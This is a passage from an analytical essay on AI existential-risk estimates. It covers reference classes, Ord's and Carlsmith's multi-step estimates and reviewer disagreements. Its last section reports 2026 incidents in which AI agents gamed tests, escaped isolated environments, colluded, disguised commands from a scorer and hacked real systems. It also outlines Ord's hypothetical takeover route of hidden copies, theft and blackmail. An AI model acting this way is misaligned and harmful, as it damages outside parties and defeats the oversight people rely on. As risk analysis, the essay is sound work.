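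Freitas-Groff lists two other differences without deciding which matters more. Humans can design AI, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like, but AI might also improve itself much faster than any animal can evolve. He also had to convert a process lasting tens of thousands of years into a fifty-year risk. He gave some weight to the possibility that AI changes the world no faster than a biological species would, in which case it would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. He gave the rest to measuring time by computation, in which case AI could go through the equivalent of human history in that period.

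#### Other human species

A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested Neanderthals and other early humans as a closer comparison. They lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and competed for the same resources, and AI might compete with us more directly than we did with elephants.

Freitas-Groff thought *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one species, the Neanderthals, out of roughly 18 in the genus *Homo*. He found the evidence about *Homo floresiensis*, the small humans of an Indonesian island, too rough to count. Some populations interbred with *Homo sapiens* instead of dying out, and according to the best paper he found, climate change caused most of the extinctions. One in 18 is 5.6%, close to his average for species in general, but he thought the figure too uncertain to include.

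The denominator is probably too large. Many of those species died out before *Homo sapiens* could have met them, so they are no evidence about what happens when a more capable human species arrives. If only five (an arbitrary number) were still around, one victim would make the rate 20%. None of the contemporaries survives as a separate species today, so the rate could be anywhere from zero, if the climate caused every extinction, to 100%, if *Homo sapiens* did. This class is the most similar to our situation, but it also has the least usable data.

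### Mass deaths in recorded history

There are no past human extinctions to count, but there are smaller catastrophes. Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is a rate of about 2% a year. All were famines, wars or epidemics. Across his longer list, events ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare. That implies a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

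He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to that 5%. The 10 points are his own judgement and refer to an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, not to extinction.

Extending the same pattern to 100% deaths would give an extinction rate of 0.02% a year, or 2% per century. Steinhardt doesn't take this step, and humanity's long survival is a good reason not to. At that rate, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−40). Either the pattern breaks down before 100%, or the past five centuries have been far more dangerous than the rest of human history.

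#### Extending the record of wars

Vasco Grilo has argued that for wars the pattern breaks down very sharply. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he estimated the share of the world's population that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. The worst year was just under 1%. He then fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the share X exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

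Here m is the smallest value the distribution allows, and α controls how quickly large values become rare. Extinction means x = 1, so its yearly probability is m^α. If α is 1, as in Steinhardt's pattern, events with a hundred times as many deaths are a hundred times rarer, and if α is 4, they are a hundred million times rarer.

When Grilo included all years with deaths above about 0.1% of the population, he estimated an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. When he used only the 32 worst years, where the curve is much steeper (α is about 4), the risk fell to 9 in a trillion a year. That is about one in a billion per century, which is 100,000 times lower than Ord's figure for all natural hazards. He concluded that it would take extraordinary evidence to justify giving a conflict involving AI, nuclear weapons or engineered germs a decent chance of causing extinction.

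The 32 worst years are weaker evidence than they seem. The deadliest were in the first half of the seventeenth century, the period of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), so the steep part of the curve may reflect little more than that war. Those years rank highest only after Grilo's correction for missing records, which relies on estimates by the database's compiler, Peter Brecke, who considered them barely better than wild guesses. Without the correction, the worst years are during the two world wars.

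An earlier analysis by Grilo, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, shows how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of distribution. He fitted 111 types of distribution to war deaths from 1816 to 2014. Among the 100 that fitted best, the median yearly extinction risk was about 6 in 100 trillion, while the arithmetic mean was 0.13%, 20 billion times higher. Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme models dominate the mean. Critics replied that only one of the models can be right, and that if nobody knows which, a small chance that a high-risk model is right adds more to the overall risk than all the low-risk models together.

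Some of the high estimates can't be right, because humanity would almost certainly not have survived the past six centuries at those rates. But removing them doesn't justify a figure of one in trillions. Stephen Clare, another researcher, used a Pareto distribution to estimate a yearly risk of 0.0124%, which he now agrees was too high. Even so, someone who gives his model a 1% chance of being right should put the yearly risk at about one in a million, more than 100,000 times Grilo's figure from the 32 worst years.

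Clare also objected that the distribution has changed. The Second World War was so large partly because of new weapons and a more connected world, and he thinks the scope for destruction has grown since then. Grilo answered that better defences tend to accompany better weapons, and that conflict deaths as a share of population have shown no clear upward trend since 1400.

Another commenter pointed out that applying the same method to 200 years of asteroid deaths would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible. Grilo replied that the worst war year came within a factor of a few hundred of extinction, whereas the worst asteroid year fell short by a factor of at least ten million. This makes his method less unreliable for wars than for asteroids, but it still has to extrapolate far beyond the data, by a factor of a few hundred.

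The most useful objection for AI came from a reader who parodied the argument, asking whether the rarity of deaths from cars and factory machines would prove that AI, another machine, could not cause extinction. Grilo agreed that it would not, because cars share none of the features that might make AI dangerous. Citing Steinhardt, he thought past extinctions of species were a better reference class, and that a yearly risk of 6 in 100 trillion from AI would make no sense. He still considers the record of wars good evidence against extinction through an AI war, but he worries more that AI systems could gradually outcompete humans, and battlefield deaths provide no evidence about that risk.

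### The doomsday argument

*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) reaches a high figure without using any record of disasters. It starts from the doomsday argument, which again treats us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If a thousand times as many were still to come, we would be among the first 0.1%, which would be surprising.

Let r be the number of people born so far and N the number who will ever be born. Simpson finds that the probability density of N is r/N² for any N above r. Adding this up from r to r + B gives the chance that no more than B further people will be born:

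B/(B + r)

At 140 million births a year, B for a century is 14 billion, and the chance is 14/114, or 12%. Simpson also allowed for r being wrong by up to a factor of three, and estimated a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the twenty-first century, which he describes as roughly 0.2% a year.

A constant risk of 0.2% a year is incompatible with 200,000 years of survival. Simpson avoids the conflict by measuring time in births, so the implied yearly risk was far lower when there were few people. Ord similarly counted lives instead of years and arrived at 1 in 20.

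Critics often object that the answer depends on whether "we" means *Homo sapiens*, all humans and their ancestors, or people born since 1945. Simpson replies that a man born in Scotland can count the people born south of him in his town, in Scotland or in Europe, and each count is a fair guide to how many in the same group were born north of him. The answers differ because the groups differ in size. However, it is a mistake to choose a boundary because it is close by. There is always some recent landmark to start from, so counting only births since the first nuclear weapons would wrongly make the end look imminent.

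This answers one form of the objection well, but it still assumes random sampling, which is as disputed here as it was for the anthropic shadow. The figure also has little to do with AI. It covers every cause of extinction, with no way to divide the total among them, and Simpson would have reached much the same number in a world without AI.

### Reference class tennis

Forecasters call an argument "reference class tennis" when each side keeps responding with the reference class that suits it. A sceptic cites 81 harmless inventions, a pessimist cites the extinction of the mammoths, and neither has a reason to stop. Critics such as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AI has no suitable reference class.

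Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not decisive. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread shows roughly what range is reasonable and what a person has to believe to hold an extreme view. Someone who wants a prior above 50% must rely heavily on the megafauna and not divide by the number of apes, while someone who wants one below 1 in 10,000 must rely almost entirely on wars and asteroids.

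A common rule is to choose the narrowest reference class that still has enough cases. This works well for house fires and car insurance, but the narrowest class for superhuman AI is empty, and the rule doesn't determine which way to widen it. Simpson's advice against picking convenient boundaries would help stop people from choosing a class to get the prior they want. It would help more if they could choose before knowing the outcomes, but everyone in this debate already knows, for example, that the mammoths went extinct.

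Steinhardt's approach is more promising. He asks what drove past catastrophes and looks for technologies that share those features. Most inventions share none of them, which explains why so many have been harmless and why that record is only weak reassurance about AI. The recurring drivers include self-copying organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and groups of people who coordinate to gain land or power. He thinks AI resembles both, since software can copy itself and AI systems may learn to coordinate in larger groups than people can.

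But this approach requires a view about how AI will behave. Whether future systems will seek power, act together against people and manage without them is exactly what optimists and pessimists disagree about. Suppose q is the probability that superhuman AI, once it arrives, would affect people as humans affected the megafauna, with a 50% chance of extinction. Otherwise it would be like one of the 81 inventions, with a 0.6% chance. The prior is then:

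0.5q + 0.006(1 − q)

The prior is about 1.1% if q is 1% and about 10.5% if q is 20%. The 0.5 and the 0.006 come from past frequencies, but nearly all of the difference between the two priors comes from q, and there is no record we can use to determine q.

The evidence used to choose a reference class is already reflected in the prior. Someone who switches from inventions to species because AI might pursue its own goals would count that argument twice if they then multiplied the prior by a Bayes factor for goal-seeking AI. An optimist would make the same mistake by choosing inventions because they expect people to stay in control, then lowering the estimate again for that reason.

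## Estimates built by multiplying steps: Ord and Carlsmith

The comparisons with past inventions and species left open how likely a very capable AI would be to turn against people and win. Ord and Carlsmith estimate this more directly. Each uses conditional decomposition, which means splitting the route to catastrophe into steps, judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. Ord used two steps and got 10% by 2120. Carlsmith used six and at first got 5% by 2070.

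### Ord's two factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from what he takes to be the overall view of AI researchers, that there is about a one-in-two chance of AI agents this century that outperform humans at almost every task. He then gives a chance of about one in five that such agents would bring about an existential catastrophe:

1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Ord bases the one in two on a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, as Ord reports in an extract from the book (*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, Nautilus, 2020). They would presumably have given more than 50% for 2120, so his one in two is a cautious reading of the survey.

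The one in five is Ord's own judgement. His case for it has four main premises:

1. Humans control their future because of their mental abilities, and this kind of AI would surpass those abilities in almost every domain.
2. Developers would probably fail to give it human values. These are too subtle to write down as a reward function (the rule that scores an AI's behaviour in training), and nobody can yet infer them fully from what people do. Some developers would hardly try, because they mainly want to win a war or make a profit.
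3. An AI with the wrong values would have reasons to resist shutdown, protect its reward function and gather resources. Since people would interfere, it would also have a reason to hide these aims until they could no longer stop it.
4. If it were much more intelligent than people, it would probably win.

For the last premise, Ord describes one possible route. The system hides copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money, and bribes or blackmails people into helping it. Human criminals have already done all of this online. The system could then gain much more power, for example by designing new weapons or manipulating world leaders.

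Ord doesn't give these premises separate probabilities. If his conclusion requires all four, and each is equally likely given the ones before it, then each must have a probability of about 67% for all four to have a one-in-five chance of being true.

Ord also departs from the survey here. Half the researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome from such AI at 5% or more. Using 5% as the second factor would have given a total of 2.5%, a quarter of his figure. He cites the survey result only to show that concern about AI is not a fringe position.

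Neither factor uses the natural extinction rate, so Ord's estimate for AI would still be 10% if asteroids had hit the Earth ten times as often. He writes in the book that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 is not so far from him, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move between the two figures. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 (odds of 1:99 to 1:9) takes a Bayes factor of 11, while reaching 1 in 10 from his figure for natural risk would take a factor of about 1,100.

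### Whether Ord has changed his figure

In his 2024 talk, Ord changed parts of his argument but gave no new estimate. When he wrote the book, the most advanced systems were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent. By 2024 they were language models, which are not agents unless people build them into agents, so Ord said the threat scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them. These models had also been trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, so he thought the difficulty was now making AI care about ethics rather than teaching it about ethics. But the race to build advanced AI had spread from a few laboratories to the world's largest companies, which makes it more tempting to cut corners on safety.

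In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He also favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. Wiblin's summary of the interview doesn't give a new estimate to replace the 1 in 10.

The 2038 date doesn't fit well with the original calculation, because someone who sees an even chance of such AI by 2038 should put the chance by 2120 well above one half. If that chance is 90%, a one-in-five risk afterwards gives a total of 18%. To keep the total at 10%, the one-in-five risk would have to fall to one in nine. So either Ord's total should now be higher, or he should have become more optimistic about what happens once the AI exists.

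### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the route to catastrophe into more steps. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

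Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
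| **Damage:** some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his feasibility estimate mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. He expects strong incentives because many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world, although collections of narrow systems might be able to do the same work.

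Carlsmith is less sure about alignment difficulty because the premise requires safe systems to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to use. Current training methods reward good behaviour without directly controlling a system's objectives, which supports the premise. But developers might remove most power-seeking by training against it, and testing might reveal much of the rest. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith considers this fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, and the developers would have to miss the deception.

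If dangerous systems look attractive, Carlsmith thinks the less responsible developers will probably use them and pressure others to follow. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of humanity losing control of its future. After a disaster on that scale, governments could recall products, pass laws or agree on a worldwide ban. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led the United States to build less nuclear power. But the response might come too late if AI is advancing very quickly, or fail if safe systems are more expensive than risky ones. Some systems might also behave well for years, until misbehaving no longer puts them at risk.

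The 5% doubt about the last premise allows for the possibility that a future run by such systems would be good anyway.

Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. He leaves out other AI catastrophes, including those in which people misuse a system that obeys them. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

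If APS systems become feasible, Carlsmith's other five numbers multiply to a 7.9% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Ord puts the chance at 20% if AI surpasses humans at almost every task, but he allows fifty more years, describes somewhat more capable AI and may be counting more kinds of disaster.

#### Why he raised the estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, mainly because he decided that an estimate of 5% implied too little worry about the systems once they existed.

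In his later essay, Carlsmith gave an example of how such a mistake can happen. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be alarmingly capable. Thinking about it from a distance, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. If they would say 50% on seeing the alarming model, and they trust that reaction, their overall figure should already be 42%. The conditional probability is the weak point, because it is hard to vividly imagine a situation that hasn't happened yet.

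He also noticed that someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence arrives. An exception is a person in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their estimate of dying is 8%, but it will rise to 10% if they learn that the waterfall exists. Similarly, Carlsmith's estimate should rise as APS systems come closer.

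That effect can't explain the whole increase. Setting both feasibility and incentives to 100% raises the product only to 9.9%, so a figure above 10% also requires a higher probability for a later premise, or for routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 56% each would bring the product above 10% without changing the others. Carlsmith does not seem to have published a revised set of premises.

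### How far the factors must fall

A sceptic could bring Carlsmith's 5.1% down to 1%, or to 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's figure for natural risk. They could do this by rejecting one of the six premises and accepting the other five as they are, or by lowering all six in the same proportion.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Alone, for 1% | Alone, for 1 in 10,000 | All six, for 1% | All six, for 1 in 10,000 |
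|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 13% | 0.13% | 49% | 23% |
| Incentives | 80% | 16% | 0.16% | 61% | 28% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 8% | 0.08% | 30% | 14% |
| Damage | 65% | 13% | 0.13% | 49% | 23% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 8% | 0.08% | 30% | 14% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 18% | 0.18% | 72% | 34% |

Someone who doubts only one of the six premises must be more than 99.8% sure it is false to reach an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Spreading the doubt across all six can produce the same estimate without giving any premise a probability below 14%. But a small, consistent bias in every answer could also produce an estimate that low by mistake.

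Ord's calculation has only two factors, so doubt can be divided among fewer steps. If the AI has a 50% chance of arriving, a total risk of 1% requires a conditional risk of 1 in 50, compared with the 1 in 5,000 calculated earlier for a total of 1 in 10,000.

### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews, by philosophers, AI safety researchers and others, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters, people with a proven record of forecasting on short-run questions, about the same premises.

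| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
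| Superforecasters (2023 median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
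| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is missing from the table because he used a shorter version of the argument. He gave the highest estimate, over 77%, which is nearly four million times Thorstad's. The median of the twelve individual reviewers is just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's original figure, but their estimates vary so much that the median is weak support for his. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, and in the Alignment Newsletter he wrote that something like 4% would be better because he had underestimated one premise.

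Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but from very different expectations. Wallace thought people would probably not build APS systems by 2070, but that serious damage was almost certain if the earlier premises held. The engineer expected people to build the systems but thought warnings and corrections would probably prevent serious damage. If we learned that APS systems were feasible, the product of Wallace's numbers would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would hardly change.

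The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected people to contain the problem, and many doubted that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith wrote that he had lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and he thought the catastrophe premise was largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill matters less.

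Selection could also bias estimates by people who work on AI risk. Carlsmith admits that he and the people he talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for being worried about them.

#### Thorstad's lowest figure

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and nearly all the difference comes from their probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Replacing only those two probabilities with Carlsmith's, which are both 40%, would raise Thorstad's total to 0.7%.

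Thorstad mainly doubts instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) and Turner and colleagues (2021) have tried to support this claim with mathematical theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges for such theorems and argues that both attempts face them. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on models of agents that maximise a mathematical function, so his informal argument could hold even if the theorems fail. But Thorstad also wanted a stronger positive case for the informal argument. He has criticised Carlsmith's report at length in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*.

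The lack of a better argument doesn't justify 0.1%, though it is reasonable to ask for one. Suppose Thorstad gave the informal argument a 10% chance of being right and agreed that, if it is right, alignment is 40% likely to be difficult. He would then have to give that premise a probability of at least 4%. At 4%, his total would rise fortyfold, to about 1 in 110,000, and most of the remaining gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's would come from his 0.5% for disempowerment. He would need separate reasons for being so confident that people could recover control.

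### Whether multiplying hides the danger

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected to both the numbers and the method. Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his hope came from the chance that advanced AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

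He doubts that warnings will help much. In his view, an AI that is 90% of the way to designing a dangerous molecular machine can't do 90% of the harm, so there may be little time between the first serious accident and a system nobody can stop. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve gradually. For example, the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of further work.

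Soares objects that people using this method avoid very high probabilities because giving them feels overconfident, so their answers stay near the middle. If every answer is 50%, the result depends only on the number of steps, and three steps give 12.5% while six give 1.6%. This problem is often called the multiple-stage fallacy.

Soares showed that the same habit can produce the opposite conclusion. In his example, humanity needs three things to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take safety seriously. Moderate-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He stressed that these were not his own numbers.

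Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, for example if competent researchers solved the problem in 15 years. He also argued that some predictions do require several things to happen, and that splitting them up makes this visible. Anyone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should have to estimate each part. The steps need to match how the events depend on one another.

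Dependence between steps can change the estimate a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at managing AI. If it is, alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment each have an independent 80% chance. If it isn't, none of them happens. Each step then has an average probability of 40%, and multiplying the three averages gives 6.4%. But the true chance of all three is half of 0.8³, or 25.6%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because once the first step happens, we know the world is bad at managing AI, so each remaining step has an 80% chance rather than 40%.

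There is some evidence that people do this. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. In a survey for an essay by Bates, the average direct answer was 23.2%, while the average answers to each step multiplied to 18.7%. The direct estimates are about 1.2 to 5 times the multiplied ones. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because direct estimates can include routes that the steps leave out, and multiplying a group's median answers doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' products. Even if bias did explain all of it, a fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's 5% to about 25%, still far below Soares's 77%, so most of the gap between them comes from disagreement about AI.

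Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose review put the risk at 30%, had a related complaint. He thought the report should ask how humanity could reach a stable, safe position. Asking instead whether one group of systems will cause a disaster makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that disempowered humanity, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

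Carlsmith agreed that safety requires a state in which nobody releases such a system, and that the report could have stressed this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, including misuse of AI and unrelated catastrophes. Lifland accepted that those were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Both methods have to account for dependence between developers, who may copy one another's mistakes or learn from them.

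### Uncertainty in every factor

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, uses almost the same steps but reaches a much lower best estimate of 1.6% for the risk from out-of-control AI. Unlike Carlsmith's 5%, this estimate assumes that people build AGI and has no deadline.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked how likely each step was. Bates then treated each step's probability as a range, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed for a different problem. A catastrophe requires every step to happen, so one very low probability makes the total low. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

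A simpler case shows how this works. Suppose there are two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. That gives four equally likely worlds, with total risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four, but the average is 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities of 50%.

Somebody who can't tell which world they are in should use the average risk across the possible worlds. So uncertainty about the steps does not lower the chance of catastrophe, as long as the errors in different steps are unrelated. If the same mistake affects several steps, the average risk is higher than the product of the steps' average probabilities. Bates's 1.6% is closer to the risk in a typical world, because the method behind it gives rare high-risk worlds much less weight than an ordinary average would. Multiplying the survey's average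 answers still gives 18.7%.

The essay is more convincing about what to study. If most of the risk is in a few possible worlds, finding out which kind we live in would be very valuable. Bates suggests asking how likely the alignment problem is to be easy, because that would separate the low-risk worlds from the high-risk ones early on. Bates also doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, noting that a bone marrow donor would think hard about a procedure with that chance of killing them.

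### The first factor and the meaning of "precipice"

*Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay written when Ord's book was new, argues that he dramatically overestimates the risk from AI. One of its objections is that his one-in-two estimate draws on surveys of AI researchers, who have a poor record of predicting their own field. They expected far too much from the systems of the 1950s and 1960s, and again from those of the 1980s.

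This was a good reason for caution in 2020, but it is a weak reason to lower the estimate now that Ord's median date for transformative AI is only twelve years away. Even in 2020, it could not have lowered the estimate very far on its own. Halving the chance that such AI arrives by 2120 halves Ord's total to 5%. Lowering the total to 1 in 10,000 without changing his one in five would require the chance of arrival to be 1 in 2,000.

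The essay also explains why the exact figure matters. Ord calls our time a precipice because humanity couldn't survive many centuries at such a high level of risk, which is a stronger claim than that the risks deserve more attention. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to one half in about four centuries.

But a lower AI figure would not by itself refute that claim. Reducing AI from 10% to 1% and keeping Ord's other figures lowers the total to about 1 in 10, and at that rate the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to one half in about seven centuries. The essay therefore has to challenge Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics too. It does so with its own chain of conditions: a deadly enough germ must be possible, somebody must be able to make it, somebody must succeed in releasing it, and both public health measures and medicine must fail. Soares's warning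 about long chains applies here too, because a government or cult that managed the early steps might also have planned for the later ones.

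## What evidence from AI systems adds to each step

Ord and Carlsmith made their estimates before AI agents could work unsupervised for a day. By late 2026 AI companies had such agents, and some of these agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. How much such a finding should raise an estimate depends on its Bayes factor. An alarming finding that optimists and pessimists both expected has a factor close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's estimate. Nobody has the data to calculate these factors, so the values below are rough judgements.

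### Arrival of highly capable agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the company's models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards stop them. In similar tests at Anthropic, single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

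Evidence about AI research bears more directly on how soon more powerful systems will arrive, because AI could speed up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations.

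This evidence can at most double Ord's estimate, because he already gives arrival an even chance. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that chance to 90%, which gives the earlier total of 18%, and a factor of 99 would raise the total only to 19.8%. The estimates of people who thought arrival unlikely, such as Carlsmith's reviewer Wallace, could rise by a larger factor.

The limit of two assumes that Ord's second factor, the one-in-five chance of catastrophe after arrival, stays the same. If the systems arrive early, people have less time to make them safe, so that factor could rise too.

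Current agents may also be further from Ord's threshold than their test results suggest. He told Wiblin that a newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, with great potential but no experience of running a company or handling a political crisis. He guessed that reaching senior-level competence could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

### Unintended goals

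The Hugging Face attack is also striking evidence of what AI agents do when left alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

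The agents' main purpose was to pass a test. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve. They had found a way to produce the correct answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about the scorer. Some agents ran experiments whose results would help the group, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own exercises. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

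Cotra wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was comparing it with the typical known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent tampered with a test. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

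Much of the evidence fits the commenter's explanation. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed during the attack. The disguised commands were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these exercises.

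But this explanation is close to what pessimists predicted. If instrumental convergence holds, which Thorstad doubts, a system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and started collecting access and passwords for the group. The disagreement is therefore more about whether training can stop this behaviour, and whether it would ever serve a goal that outlasts a single task, than about why the agents did it.

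Anthropic reported similar evidence in September 2026, when it published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In July the company had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that reading in September, after its researchers had restarted the most serious run from various points with stronger signs that the outside systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing.

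It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. The company also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which the model from the worst incident did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

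Earlier laboratory studies are harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 of them, covering systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence's quality and direction rather than a probability. Several experiments had found deception, but the evidence on whether AI could copy itself without help was contradictory. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to ordinary use. The 2026 incidents partly address this weakness because the agents attacked real systems, although the companies had set them hacking tasks and removed the usual safeguards.

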